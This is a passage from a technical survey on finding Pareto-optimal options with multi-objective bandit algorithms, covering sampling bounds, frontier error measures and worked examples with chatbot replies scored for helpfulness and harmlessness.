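where K is the number of options, d the number of objectives, t the round, N the number of times the learner has observed the option, and δ the permitted probability of error. After 125 rounds, with 25 ratings for each of the five replies and δ = 0.05, the half-width is about 1.1. The scores themselves only run from 0 to 1, so at that point these intervals exclude nothing.

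The figures of 150 and 385 ratings are therefore too low for a procedure with a proven guarantee, though such proofs are very conservative. Kaufmann and Richert used narrower intervals in their experiments than their theorem requires, and the error rate was still well below the 10% they had allowed.

### What adaptive sampling saves

With a fixed dataset, someone collects all the ratings first and the learner goes through steps 3 and 4 once. If the dataset has 25 ratings per reply, the learner ends with five undecided replies and can't ask for more ratings. Collecting 385 ratings per reply beforehand would work, but choosing that number requires knowing how close the scores are.

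Sampling in rounds adjusts the number of ratings to how hard each reply is to classify. In the five-reply example, this cuts the total by only 15%, because the learner can stop rating A after about 100 ratings but needs about 385 for each of the others. The saving is much larger if we add 95 replies that score 0.1 on both objectives. The learner can eliminate each of them after about 25 ratings, so it needs roughly 4,000 ratings in all, compared with 38,500 if it rates all 100 replies equally often.

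Experiments show the same pattern. Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, study websites where people compare answers from two unnamed language models, treating areas such as mathematics and coding as separate objectives. Their algorithm accepts models that are surely on the frontier, rejects those that surely aren't, and concentrates new comparisons on the rest. They tested it against a version that used the same estimates and stopping threshold but didn't eliminate any models. On three sets of real votes, that version needed between 4 and 17 times as many comparisons. On artificial problems with models of varied quality, the ratio ranged from 1.25 to 111. When every dominated model was equally hard to classify, the two versions needed almost exactly the same number of comparisons.

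These savings depend on the baseline. A baseline that sampled all pairs of models equally but fitted a statistical model to the votes needed only 1.2 times as many comparisons as the adaptive algorithm on one of the three datasets, though 18 times as many on another. Shan and colleagues also drew the votes repeatedly from old logs, after removing ties and cases where the voter disliked both answers, so the experiments don't show how the algorithm performs with a live and changing public.

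*Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) also uses estimated margins to decide which candidate language-model prompts to drop.

A learner can also do better than sampling all the survivors equally. In each round, Kaufmann and Richert's algorithm takes the most promising option it hasn't confirmed, finds the option most likely to dominate it, and samples whichever of the two it has tried less. On random problems with five options, this took 20 to 25% fewer samples than equal sampling with elimination.

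They also simulated a choice among 20 Covid-19 vaccination strategies, using averages from a real booster trial that measured three immune responses. Two of the strategies were Pareto optimal. On the same problem, Crepon and colleagues later needed 17,909 samples on average, compared with 39,000 for the earlier algorithm. Part of the difference may come from their less rigorous stopping threshold, although their algorithm made no mistakes in 2,000 runs. Even 17,909 samples is about six times the 2,883 participants in the real trial. Adaptive sampling reduces the number of samples needed, but identifying the frontier exactly can still take far more than a study can collect.

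Each round adds a delay because the learner has to wait for an answer before choosing the next question. Because a vaccine's effects take weeks to measure, Kaufmann and Richert suggest choosing patients' treatments in batches instead of one at a time. Human raters also take time to answer, so batches of questions would suit them too.

### Three meanings of "online"

Papers on conflicting objectives use "online" for different things. It can mean *adaptive data collection*, where earlier answers determine the next question, as in Shan and colleagues' comparisons of language models. A vote for a bad model during the test only uses up a comparison, and only the final answer needs to be right.

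It can also mean *acting while learning*, where each trial affects someone. A doctor who tests drugs by prescribing them gives some patients an inferior drug before finding out which drugs are better. Kim, Iyengar and Zeevi want to limit this loss, known as Pareto regret, and still identify the whole frontier. Their algorithm deliberately explores in relatively few rounds and reuses that data in later ones, so it can keep learning about all the options while mostly choosing good ones.

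Shi studies a setting in which a learner can observe more options than it acts on. For example, a phone can test several wireless links in each round but sends its data over only one. The tests improve its estimates of every link it tried, but only the chosen link affects the user. A chatbot could similarly draft several replies, have a reviewer score them all, and send one.

Finally, "online" can mean adjusting a finished model to a user's weights at the time of use. VALUEFLOW, in which a request names values and how strongly to express them, does this. *Multi-Objective Learning to Predict Pareto Fronts Using Hypervolume Maximization* (Deist, Grewal and colleagues, 2021) mentions neural networks that take a user's weights as an input, but its own method trains a set of networks to produce a spread of outputs, and the user picks one after seeing them all instead of giving weights. One example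 is redrawing a photograph in the style of a painting, where people can't easily say how much of the photograph to keep until they see some results.

When a user moves a finished model's slider from helpfulness towards harmlessness, the system selects a different point on a frontier it estimated earlier. This is not learning over rounds, because the estimate stays the same. If the estimate omitted D, no slider position will produce D. A company may record what users select and use it to retrain the model, but then it is collecting data again.

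### Measuring how wrong an estimated frontier is

Single-objective learning has an obvious measure of error, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one. An estimated frontier is a set, and researchers measure its errors in several ways:

- *Exact recovery* requires the returned set to equal the Pareto set.
- *ε-Pareto optimality* concerns the quality of what the learner returns. An option qualifies if no other option beats it by more than ε on every objective at once.
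- *Coverage within ε* concerns what is missing. It requires that, for every truly undominated option, the learner returns one that is at most ε worse on each objective.
- The *Hausdorff distance* is the greatest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point in the other, with options plotted by their scores.
- The *hypervolume* of a set is the volume of score space that it dominates above a fixed reference point, which is an area when there are two objectives. The *hypervolume gap* is the true frontier's hypervolume minus that of the returned set.

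With a reference point of (0, 0), the true frontier (A, B, C and D) has a hypervolume of 0.53. The next table compares five possible answers, none of which recovers the frontier exactly. The second and third columns give the smallest ε for which each answer meets the definition.

| Returned options | ε for quality | ε for coverage | Hausdorff distance | Hypervolume gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.1 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |
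| A, B, D | 0 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| A, D | 0 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| B, C | 0 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.18 |

The first answer contains a false inclusion and the second a false omission. The Hausdorff distance is the same for both. The false inclusion doesn't affect the hypervolume gap, because B and C already dominate all the area that E dominates.

Deist and colleagues favour hypervolume because it rewards a set for being both close to the frontier and spread along it. The balance between the two depends on the reference point. In the table, B and C have a slightly smaller gap than A and D. If the reference point moves to (−1, −1), A and D dominate an area of 3.19 and B and C only 2.70, so the ranking reverses. The lower reference point gives extreme options more weight, and the scores provide no basis for choosing one reference point over the other.

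Shi allows mixtures on the grounds that a system can divide its time between options. With mixtures, the true frontier's hypervolume rises to 0.62, and returning A, B and D leaves no gap.

Shi's version has a more serious weakness with noisy feedback, because it scores the learner on observed outcomes, including luck, instead of the true averages of the options the learner chose. If ratings are yes or no, a single rater who calls one reply both helpful and harmless produces an outcome of (1, 1), whose hypervolume is larger than the true frontier's. The measured gap is then zero, although the learner may know almost nothing about the frontier.

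Even when the learner recovers the frontier exactly, a user may be unable to choose well from it. In *Estimating Quality in Multi-Objective Bandits Optimization*, Durand and Gagné (2017) ask how accurate the estimated scores must be for the user's preferred option to stay the same. With a weighted sum, the possible errors in two options' scores must add up to less than the difference between their totals. A user who gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 prefers A, with a total of 0.69, to B, with 0.64, so the errors must add up to less than 0.05. After 150 ratings of each reply, the learner could be sure that both were undominated, but each score could still be off by 0.08, which is enough to make B look better.

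The most important difference in the table is between quality, which means returning only good options, and coverage, which means returning all of them. A learner that returns only B has perfect quality, since B is Pareto optimal, but poor coverage.

Papers combine the two promises in different ways. Kim, Iyengar and Zeevi require the learner to return every Pareto optimal option and allow extra options only if they are within ε of being undominated. Kaufmann and Richert consider that condition and two weaker ones. One lets the learner leave out a Pareto optimal option if it returns another that is nearly as good on every objective. The other limits the learner to k near-optimal options and requires the complete Pareto set only if the learner returns fewer than k.

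Weaker guarantees can require far fewer samples. In the paper's random problems with five options and two objectives, finding one option within 0.005 of being undominated took 811 samples on average, while finding all the Pareto optimal ones to the same tolerance took 150,844. Raising the permitted gap in coverage from 0.01 to 0.05 also reduced the number of samples by up to 86%, and the returned sets still contained more than 90% of the Pareto optimal options on average.

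## Guarantees for finding every undominated option in a finite list

Suppose a learner must return the exact Pareto set of a finite list, with at most a 5% chance of error. An upper bound is a number of ratings that is enough for a particular procedure to do this, and a lower bound is an average number that no such procedure can use fewer than. For the five replies, the bounds given below are roughly 69,000 and 700 ratings. Much of the gap comes from slack in the proofs, but both bounds rise steeply when two options are nearly tied.

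In this section a round is one person's rating of one reply on both objectives. Individual ratings again have a standard deviation of 0.5.

### Gaps and elimination

Auer, Chiang and colleagues (2016), in *Pareto Front Identification from Stochastic Bandit Feedback*, showed that the geometry of the scores determines how many samples are needed. They give each option a *gap*, using definitions that Kaufmann and Richert restate. A dominated option's gap is the margin described in the previous section, which is 0.1 for E.

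For an undominated option, the gap is the smaller of two numbers:

- The distance to the nearest change of rank within the Pareto set, where this option would dominate another member or another member would dominate it. For B this is 0.1, because B would dominate C with 0.1 more harmlessness.
- The distance to the nearest dominated option. To get it, take each dominated option's gap and add its largest lead over the undominated option, if it has one. E leads D by 0.1 on helpfulness and has a gap of 0.1, so D's number is 0.2.

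| Reply | Gap | What sets it | 1/gap² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | its helpfulness lead over B | 25 |
| B | 0.1 | C's harmlessness lead over it | 100 |
| C | 0.1 | its harmlessness lead over B | 100 |
| D | 0.2 | C's helpfulness lead over it | 25 |
| E | 0.1 | how far it trails B on harmlessness and C on helpfulness | 100 |

Their procedure starts with every option active and repeats these steps:

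1. Sample each active option once.
2. Remove any option that another active option surely dominates.
3. Mark the options that surely no active option dominates.
4. Move a marked option into the answer once it can no longer turn out to dominate an unmarked one.
5. Stop when no option is active.

Step 4 can waste samples because it keeps B active while E is undecided. Kaufmann and Richert built a five-option problem in which elimination sampled one easily recognised member of the Pareto set nearly six times as often as their adaptive rule did.

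Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples is proportional to the sum of 1/gap², which is 350 for the five replies. Auer and colleagues also proved a lower bound of nearly the same form. Kaufmann and Richert give explicit constants for their own rule. Suppose there are K options and D objectives, and the noise is no wilder than a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule stops after at most

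Σᵢ (88/Δᵢ²) log[(2K(K − 1)D/δ) log(12e/Δᵢ)]

samples, where Δᵢ is option i's gap. With a standard deviation of 0.5 one doubles the gaps first, and at δ = 0.05 the total is about 69,000 rounds. The constant 88 comes from the proof and is pessimistic, so the sum is more useful for comparing problems than for planning a study.

### The fewest rounds any learner could need

Suppose a learner announces that A, B, C and D are the undominated replies. To be confident of this, it needs ratings that are hard to reconcile with every *rival problem*, meaning every table of scores with a different Pareto set. In one rival, B and C both have a harmlessness of 0.55 and all the other scores are unchanged. B then dominates C, and the right answer is A, B and D. A δ-correct learner has to get both problems right, so it can't stop until it has enough ratings to tell them apart.

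The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much evidence one rating gives, on average, against a rival. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, it is the squared difference between the true scores and the rival's, divided by 2σ². A rating of B or C therefore gives 0.05²/0.5 = 0.005 units of evidence against this rival. A rating of A gives none, because A's scores are the same in both problems.

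If the learner spends a share wₖ of its rounds on option k, the evidence per round is the average of these amounts, weighted by the shares. Crepon and colleagues apply a general theorem that Garivier and Kaufmann published in 2016. For any δ-correct procedure,

expected rounds ≥ kl(δ, 1 − δ) · T\*, where 1/T\* = max over w of min over λ of Σₖ wₖ KL(νₖ, λₖ).

Here νₖ is the true distribution of option k's ratings, and λₖ is its distribution in the rival problem. For each set of shares, the minimum selects the rival that is hardest to rule out. The maximum then selects the shares that make the hardest rival easiest to rule out. T\* is called the *characteristic time*. The other factor, kl(δ, 1 − δ), equals (1 − 2δ) log((1 − δ)/δ) and is the amount of evidence needed for an error rate of δ. It is 2.65 at δ = 0.05 and close to log(1/δ) for very small δ.

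### Finding the closest rival

The minimum is not easy to compute because there are infinitely many rivals. Crepon and colleagues search separately through the two kinds of change described earlier, in which one member comes to dominate another or an outside option escapes domination. They assume that errors are normally distributed and independent across objectives.

Suppose a member j comes to dominate a member i. Only these two need to move, and only on the objectives where i was ahead. On each of those, the rival that is hardest to detect gives both options the same score, somewhere between the true ones and closer to that of the option with more ratings. The evidence per round against it is

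(1/2σ²) · wᵢwⱼ/(wᵢ + wⱼ) · Σ (lead of i over j)²,

where the sum covers the objectives on which i leads. With equal sampling, each reply has a share of 0.2. C's only lead over B is 0.1 on harmlessness, so the pair yields 0.002 units of information per round. To accumulate 2.65 units, a learner that samples equally needs at least about 1,325 rounds on average.

An escape has no such formula. E's scores can change, and lowering B's or C's score on either objective can also help E escape. With p members and d objectives, there are dᵖ ways to choose which score to lower for each member. That makes 16 for the four undominated replies and two objectives, but about 3.5 billion for 20 members and three objectives.

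Most of these combinations can never give the smallest total change. With two objectives, each member's harmlessness minus its helpfulness is −0.7 for A, −0.2 for B, 0.1 for C and 0.6 for D. If a member's difference is larger than the difference at E's new position, the smallest change that stops it from dominating E is to lower its helpfulness. If its difference is smaller, the smallest change is to lower its harmlessness. The best combination therefore depends only on where E's difference falls among the other four, which leaves five combinations to check instead of 16. For 20 members and three objectives, at most 231 combinations remain. Each is easy to solve, and the total work is of order K pᵈ per round.

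The hardest-to-detect change that would make E undominated moves E to (0.45, 0.45), lowers B's harmlessness to 0.45 and lowers C's helpfulness to 0.45. Each of these four shifts is 0.05, but together they are easier to detect than the change that affects only B and C.

| Change to the Pareto set | Evidence per round, equal sampling | Rounds needed at δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| B comes to dominate C | 0.002 | 1,325 |
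| E becomes undominated | 0.004 | 662 |
| B comes to dominate A | 0.008 | 331 |
| C comes to dominate B | 0.008 | 331 |
| D comes to dominate C | 0.008 | 331 |

The learner has to rule out every row, so the near-tie between B and C determines how many rounds it needs. By the time it has separated B from C, it has collected twice the evidence it needs about E and four times what it needs about A. The number of rounds also scales with the inverse square of the lead. If C were ahead of B by 0.01 instead of 0.1, the learner would need about 132,500 rounds, even though a user who took B instead of C would give up only 0.01 of harmlessness.

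Equal sampling is not optimal. The shares that solve the max-min problem are about 38% each for B and C, 13% for E, and 5% each for A and D. These shares make it equally hard to rule out the alternatives in which B dominates C, B dominates A, D dominates C, or E is undominated. T\* is then about 262, which reduces the lower bound to about 694 rounds. Good allocation can therefore roughly halve the number of extra rounds that the near-tie requires, but can't eliminate them.

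### Track-and-Stop

The best shares depend on the true scores, which the learner doesn't have. Garivier and Kaufmann's *Track-and-Stop* method, which they designed for finding a single best option, uses estimates in their place:

1. Treat the current averages as the true scores and find the closest rival problem.
2. Shift the sampling shares towards the options that would do most to rule it out.
3. Sample the option that is furthest behind its share, while making sure that every option gets some samples.
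4. Stop when the total evidence against the closest rival passes a threshold that depends on δ.

Crepon and colleagues adapted this to Pareto sets. They contributed an efficient way to search for the closest rival in step 1, which the learner has to repeat as its averages change. Their method adjusts the shares a little at a time instead of solving for the best shares in every round.

Estimating the ideal shares while sampling may require few extra samples. Xue and colleagues tested a Track-and-Stop method on finding the best of four language models by a weighted sum of ratings. It stopped after 61,797 samples on average, statistically indistinguishable from the 61,938 taken by a version that knew the true scores and therefore the ideal shares. Equal sampling took 87,600.

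The optimality guarantee for Track-and-Stop is asymptotic. As δ shrinks towards zero, the expected number of rounds divided by log(1/δ) approaches T\*. Studies are more likely to use δ = 0.05 or 0.1, where the method can need far more rounds than the lower bound. On the Covid-19 vaccine problem from the previous section, T\* is about 2,104, so at δ = 0.1 no method can average fewer than about 3,700 samples. Crepon and colleagues' average was 17,909, nearly five times as many. They attribute the gap to terms in the analysis that only become negligible at much smaller δ, and to their shortcut of recomputing the closest rival only once every ten samples.

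### Asking for less than the whole set

The learner can avoid paying for near-ties if it accepts a weaker goal. Kaufmann and Richert's bound shows how much two such goals help.

If the learner may return extra options within ε of being undominated, every gap below ε counts as ε. For instance, if ε is 0.2 and option E is dominated by a margin of 0.1, the learner no longer has to establish that E is dominated.

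If the learner has to return at most k options, the saving depends on how clearly the options are undominated. Each option has a largest lead over each of the others, and its margin is the smallest of these leads. D's margin is 0.3, A's and B's are 0.2, and C's is 0.1. The learner can stop once it has confirmed k options, so every gap smaller than the kth largest margin counts as equal to that margin.

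| What the learner must return | Sum of 1/gap² |
|---|---|
| exactly the Pareto set | 350 |
| the Pareto set, with extras allowed if they are within 0.2 | 125 |
| at most three undominated replies | 125 |
| one undominated reply | 56 |

Kaufmann and Richert also constructed problems in which no procedure for the at-most-k goal can do much better than their bound. For the goal that lets the learner omit an option if it returns another one nearly as good, their experiments showed large savings, but they could prove only that this relaxation doesn't make the problem harder.

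A learner that stops after k options returns the first k it confirms as undominated, without seeking a varied set. These tend to be the options with the widest leads. With k = 1, it would probably return D, the most harmless and least helpful reply. Kaufmann and Richert had early vaccine trials in mind, where the sponsor can afford to take only a few candidates further and any undominated ones are acceptable.

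In the Covid-19 experiment, each strategy combines two initial doses with a booster, and the objectives are two antibody markers and one marker of cellular immunity. Two strategies are undominated, and both use a Moderna booster. On a logarithmic scale, the strategy that starts with two Pfizer–BioNTech doses averaged 10.43, 7.61 and 4.72 on the three markers, and the one that starts with two Oxford–AstraZeneca doses averaged 10.35, 7.77 and 5.00.

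The hardest strategy to classify is one outside the Pareto set, a half-dose Pfizer–BioNTech booster after two AstraZeneca doses. It averaged 4.91 on the cellular marker, where only the second Moderna strategy scored higher, by 0.09. Individual responses on that marker have a standard deviation of about 1.24. By the removal formula above, which also covers an option with a single dominator, a study comparing only these two strategies would need at least about 2,700 people on average, nearly as many as the whole trial, to determine whether the half-dose strategy is dominated with a 10% error rate.

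When Kaufmann and Richert asked for only one or two strategies, their rule needed far fewer than the 39,000 simulated patients required to find the exact set, because it could stop without settling the status of the half-dose booster. When they allowed three, the number of patients rose sharply. There is no third undominated strategy, so the learner has to rule out all the others before it can stop. On their random problems with two objectives, the average also rose, from 811 samples for one option to 39,530 for two and 109,020 for three.

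### Budgets, posterior sampling, structure and constraints

All these results fix the error rate and let the number of samples vary. In the *fixed-budget* version, the learner has a set number of samples and tries to make an error as unlikely as possible. This suits a team that has already paid for 1,000 ratings. But the team can't promise an error rate, because the rate depends on gaps it doesn't know. *Bandit Pareto Set Identification* (2023) introduced the first algorithms for this version, including one called Empirical Gap Elimination.

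*Cost-Aware Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) studies language-model configurations that cost different amounts to evaluate. Its measure of difficulty combines each configuration's gap with the cost of evaluating the configurations that are still unresolved, so a near-tie between two expensive configurations is especially costly to resolve.

A third arrangement fixes neither the error rate nor the budget. *Bayesian Anytime Pareto Set Identification for Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) has the learner estimate the Pareto set after every observation, so an answer is available whenever sampling stops.

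*Pareto Set Identification With Posterior Sampling* (2024) uses posterior sampling to look for rivals. The learner draws random tables of scores that are plausible given the ratings so far. It doesn't calculate the closest rival exactly, so it avoids a computationally demanding search over ways to escape domination.

Known structure can make the problem easier. *Bandit Pareto Set Identification in a Multi-Output Linear Model* (2025) assumes that each option has h known features and that its scores are linear functions of them. Each rating then also gives information about unrated options. The difficulty depends mainly on the gaps of h options, so a list of 1,000 options with ten features can be about as hard as a much shorter list.

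In the constrained version of the problem, the learner must find the undominated options among those that meet certain requirements. If a reply must score at least 0.3 on harmlessness, A is excluded and the answer is B, C and D. The learner can reject an option by showing either that it breaks a requirement or that an acceptable option dominates it. *Constrained Pareto Set Identification with Bandit Feedback* (2025) proves a lower bound on the number of samples needed and gives an algorithm whose sample count is close to it.

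### When more objectives make the task easier

In Kaufmann and Richert's random problems with five options, the Pareto set was easier to find with more objectives, although one would expect the opposite. The same rule needed 150,844 samples on average with two objectives but only 20,336 with eight. With eight objectives, almost every option was undominated, and each usually beat each of the others by a wide margin on at least one objective.

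Xue and colleagues explain why this can happen. When there are two options and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the characteristic time is

T = 8/distance².

The distance is how far the true difference between the two options' score vectors would have to move to change the answer. B's scores minus C's are (0.2, −0.1), so the distance is 0.1, because raising the second entry by that much would make B dominate C. If B and C were the only replies, T would be 8/0.01 = 800, or 200 after adjusting for a standard deviation of 0.5.

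When several scores must change at once to change the correct answer, the squares of those changes add up and the distance grows. Xue and colleagues compare Pareto dominance with a *lexicographic* order, which ranks options by the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. Suppose there are two options and M objectives, where M is even and at least four, and each option leads by Δ on half of the objectives. Both options are undominated, and one can dominate only if the other loses all M/2 of its leads. T is 16/(MΔ²) for the Pareto set and 8/Δ² for the lexicographic winner, which depends on the first objective alone. Finding both Pareto optimal options is therefore M/2 times easier than finding the one lexicographic winner.

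Finding the Pareto set can also take more samples than finding the lexicographic winner. If one option leads by 1 on every objective except the last, where it leads by a small ε, it is both the lexicographic winner and the only option in the Pareto set. Reversing the last lead would change the Pareto set but not the lexicographic winner, so T is 8/ε² for the Pareto set and only 8 for the lexicographic winner. At ε = 0.1, the Pareto set takes 100 times as many samples. Neither the number of objectives nor the size of the answer determines how many samples are needed.

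Xue and colleagues also compare finding the Pareto set with finding the better option on the easiest single objective. With M objectives, finding the Pareto set can be easier by a factor of at most M/2, rounded down, so it is never easier with two objectives. For B and C, finding the Pareto set is four times harder than finding which is more helpful, because their helpfulness scores are twice as far apart as their harmlessness scores.

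Large gains seem to be rare in practice. Xue and colleagues built test problems from GPT-4's ratings of four language models on five objectives, and most of the Pareto comparisons were harder than comparing models on the easiest single objective. Real pairs of models seldom had balanced leads in both directions. The theory also assumes that errors on different objectives are independent. A rater who likes a reply may rate it higher on every objective, which would make agreement among several objectives weaker evidence than the formula implies.

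These results assume *vector feedback*, where each sample reveals an option's scores on all M objectives. *Coordinate feedback*, where each sample reveals the score on only one objective, never takes fewer samples and can take up to M times as many. The factor reaches M when one option leads by the same amount on every objective, because reversing any one of those leads would change the Pareto set, so the learner has to check them all. Finding the lexicographic winner in the same problem takes the same number of samples with either kind of feedback, since only the first objective matters.

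For B and C, a learner that asks one question at a time needs only 1.25 times as many samples if it spends the optimal 80% of its questions on harmlessness, where the lead is smaller. Each sample is one answer instead of two, so it collects fewer answers in total. This factor is never more than M, so by characteristic time, asking about one objective at a time never takes more individual answers than asking about all of them. Vector feedback is the better choice when most of the effort goes into getting a person to read the reply and one more question about it adds little.

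### Preference cones and partly known weights

Ordinary dominance makes no assumption about the weights. The earlier user who was sure that helpfulness deserved a weight between 0.4 and 0.55 could narrow the five replies to B and D. In effect, she used a different dominance rule, under which one reply dominates another if its weighted total is at least as high for every weight in that range and higher for at least one.

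A *preference cone* describes such a rule geometrically, as the set of all score differences that count as improvements. A difference of x on helpfulness and y on harmlessness belongs to this user's cone if 0.4x + 0.6y and 0.55x + 0.45y are both at least zero, which makes the total at least zero at every weight in between. The set is called a cone because doubling or halving an improvement leaves it an improvement. Under ordinary dominance, the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither score falls. The user's cone is wider, about 163 degrees instead of 90, so it ranks more pairs and leaves fewer undominated options. If she is wrong about the range, she may lose the reply she wants. For example, A has the highest total at a weight of 0.65.

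A shorter answer doesn't necessarily take fewer rounds to find. At a weight of 0.55, B's total is 0.61 and A's is 0.585, so a small error could make A look undominated. Xue and colleagues' distance formula, applied to this pair alone, gives a lower bound of about 4,280 rounds at δ = 0.05, compared with 694 for the full Pareto set of four replies. Knowing more about the weights raises the bound about sixfold here because the edge of the range is close to the weight at which A and B tie.

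Cones also complicate the search for the closest rival, since the learner must consider every direction that the cone allows. A lower bound on the number of samples for arbitrary cones has existed since 2024, but the accompanying algorithm was too slow to run on the usual test problems. *FraPPE* (Das, Shukla and Basu, 2025) simplifies the calculation enough to make it practical. With K options and L objectives, the computation per round is of order KL·min(K, L), and the number of samples approaches the lower bound as δ shrinks. The method also covers many noise distributions other than the bell curve. In tests on artificial problems and the Covid-19 data, it stopped about five to six times sooner than the competing algorithms.

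Das and colleagues state that the computation for Crepon and colleagues' method grows as Kᴸ⁺¹L³, which assumes that nearly all the options are undominated. With p undominated options, it grows as K pᴸ. In the Covid-19 problem p is only 2, so the difference in computation is much smaller than the comparison suggests. FraPPE's advantage is greatest when the Pareto set is large, when there are many objectives, or when the user's cone isn't the standard one.

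Adaptive methods gain little when all options are equally hard to classify. *Vector Optimization with Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (Ararat and Tekin, 2023) proves that, in the worst case, even a naive elimination algorithm needs close to the fewest samples possible.

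## Guarantees for approximating a continuous frontier

Suppose a developer can set a chatbot's caution anywhere from 0 to 1, and more caution makes it less helpful but more harmless. No setting dominates another, so every setting is in the Pareto set. A learner can't rate infinitely many settings, nor can it distinguish settings that are arbitrarily close. If two settings differ by 0.001 on each objective, the lower bound for finite lists implies that it takes about 5.3 million ratings on average to confirm that neither dominates the other, at a 5% error rate. Halving the difference quadruples that number, so no finite number of ratings is enough for the whole interval.

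The usual substitute for exact recovery is an *ε-cover*, a finite set of options that includes, for every point on the frontier, an option at most ε worse on each objective. To find one, the learner has to assume something about how the options are related. If the scores could jump between caution settings of 0.500 and 0.501, the learner could infer nothing about 0.5005 from ratings of those two.

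### How large a cover has to be

Suppose we score options from 0 to 1 on each of k objectives. We divide the range of every objective except the last into 1/ε equal bands, and group the options that fall in the same band on each of those objectives. From each group, we keep the option with the highest score on the last objective. The kept option is at most ε worse than any other member of its group on the earlier objectives and no worse on the last, so the kept options form an ε-cover. There are at most (1/ε)ᵏ⁻¹ of them.

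Some frontiers need fewer options, but the growth with k is hard to avoid. For example, covering a flat frontier, where every point's scores add up to 1, takes at least (1/kε)ᵏ⁻¹ options, because each option covers only a small patch. The table shows both numbers for a tolerance of 0.01.

| Objectives | Enough for any frontier | Fewest for a flat frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 1,112 |
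| 4 | 1,000,000 | 15,625 |
| 5 | 100,000,000 | 160,000 |

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2000) proved the classic result of this kind in *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources*. Their tolerance is relative, so for every option, the cover contains one whose scores, multiplied by 1 + ε, are at least as high. The argument is the same, except that each band is wider than the one below it by a factor of 1 + ε. Scores between 0.01 and 1 fall into 49 such bands when ε is 0.1, so 49 options are enough for two objectives and 2,401 for three. For a fixed number of objectives, the size of the cover is polynomial in 1/ε and in the length of the problem's description, but it is exponential in the number of objectives.

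A small cover may exist but be hard to find. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed that one can build a cover efficiently exactly when one can efficiently solve a simpler problem. Given a list of target scores, the solver must either produce an option that meets all of them or confirm that no option exceeds every target by a factor of 1 + ε. They assumed exact scores, so noisy ratings require additional work.

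Roy and colleagues avoid covering the frontier because covers can be large. They show that when the objectives are strongly convex losses, the weights serve as coordinates for the Pareto optimal settings. Their method adjusts the weights to improve an additional preference function, such as the welfare of all users. After on the order of 1/ε² rounds, it reaches a point where small changes to the weights bring almost no further improvement. The guarantee covers only one trade-off, which might be only a local optimum, and someone has to supply the preference function before the search starts.

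### Classifying designs with a statistical model

Zuluaga, Krause and Püschel (2016) developed *ε-PAL* (Pareto active learning) to cover the whole frontier using noisy evaluations. They had engineering design in mind, where each evaluation is expensive. Their method fits a *Gaussian process* to each objective. This statistical model uses the evaluations so far to give an estimate μ and a standard deviation σ for every design, including untried ones. The standard deviation is smaller near evaluated designs.

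Each round has five steps:

1. For every design, calculate the interval μ ± √β σ on each objective, where β sets the level of confidence. Together these intervals form a box in score space.
2. Keep only the part of the box that overlaps with the design's box from the previous round, so that boxes never grow.
3. Discard a design if another design's worst corner, raised by ε on every objective, is at least as good as this design's best corner.
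4. Accept a design if no remaining design's best corner beats its worst corner by ε or more on every objective.
5. Evaluate whichever accepted or undecided design has the largest box, and refit the model.

The procedure stops when no design is undecided. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accepted designs then cover the entire Pareto set to within the chosen tolerance.

Step 5 makes it possible to bound the number of evaluations. Because the learner always evaluates the design with the largest box, every box is at most about √(βγ/T) wide after T evaluations. Here γ is the *maximum information gain*, the most that T evaluations could reveal about the unknown scores. Once every box is narrower than ε, the learner can classify every design, so it needs on the order of βγ/ε² evaluations.

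For one common smoothness assumption, the squared-exponential kernel, γ grows no faster than (log T)ⁿ⁺¹, where n is the number of adjustable settings. This growth is slow for one or two settings. With ten settings and 10,000 evaluations, (log T)¹¹ is about 40 billion, so the bound has no practical use. The proof also assumes that the model describes the scores correctly.

ε-PAL works on a finite list of designs, so a continuous setting needs a grid fine enough that scores barely change between neighbouring points. A finer grid needs few extra evaluations, because β grows only with the logarithm of the number of designs. But it can require a great deal of computation, since six settings with 100 values each give a trillion designs, each with its own uncertainty box.

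### Random weights and hypervolume

A learner can also aim for a different part of the frontier in each round. Golovin and Zhang (2020), in *Random Hypervolume Scalarizations for Provable Multi-Objective Black Box Optimization*, do this by drawing new weights at random every time. Their scalarization, which turns several scores into one number, is

s(y) = (minᵢ yᵢ/λᵢ)ᵏ,

where y is the option's list of scores above the reference point and λ is a random direction with no negative entries and length 1.

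An option with scores yᵢ dominates the ray from the reference point in the direction λ up to a distance of minᵢ yᵢ/λᵢ, because beyond that the ray exceeds at least one of the option's scores. The best option for λ is the one that dominates the longest part of the ray.

Hypervolume, the volume that a set of options dominates, consists of thin wedges around these rays. The volume of each wedge is proportional to the kth power of its length. Averaging over all directions therefore gives

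hypervolume = cₖ × average over λ of [the highest s(y) among the options],

where cₖ depends only on k and equals π/4 for two objectives.

For the five replies in the earlier example, the ray halfway between the two axes leaves the dominated region at (0.5, 0.5), so its squared length is 0.5. The ray through reply D leaves the region at D, (0.3, 0.9), so its squared length is 0.9. The squared length averages about 0.675 over all directions, and multiplying that by π/4 gives the same hypervolume as before, 0.53.

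The learner picks the best option for each direction, then takes the average. A varied set scores well because a different option can win in each direction. If the learner had to pick one option for all directions, it would look for a single compromise.

Golovin and Zhang combine this with Gaussian processes. In each round their algorithm draws a direction, calculates an optimistic or randomly sampled estimate of every score, and evaluates the setting with the highest s. If all scores lie between 0 and 0.4, their theorem bounds the hypervolume gap after T rounds by a quantity of order

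k² √(nγ log T / T).

They criticize the earlier 2013 version of Zuluaga and colleagues' method because its hypervolume bound is exponential in k and because they consider its classification step unrealistic. Whether an exponential factor matters can depend on how the scores are scaled. If every score runs from 0 to a, lowering all of them by ε reduces the hypervolume by at most kεaᵏ⁻¹, which is kε when a is 1.

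They also show how to adapt any single-objective optimizer by running it on many random directions and pooling the results. The number of directions in this guarantee grows as 1/εᵏ⁺¹, times a factor that can be exponential in k². They believe this number can be reduced, but probably only by changing the algorithm.

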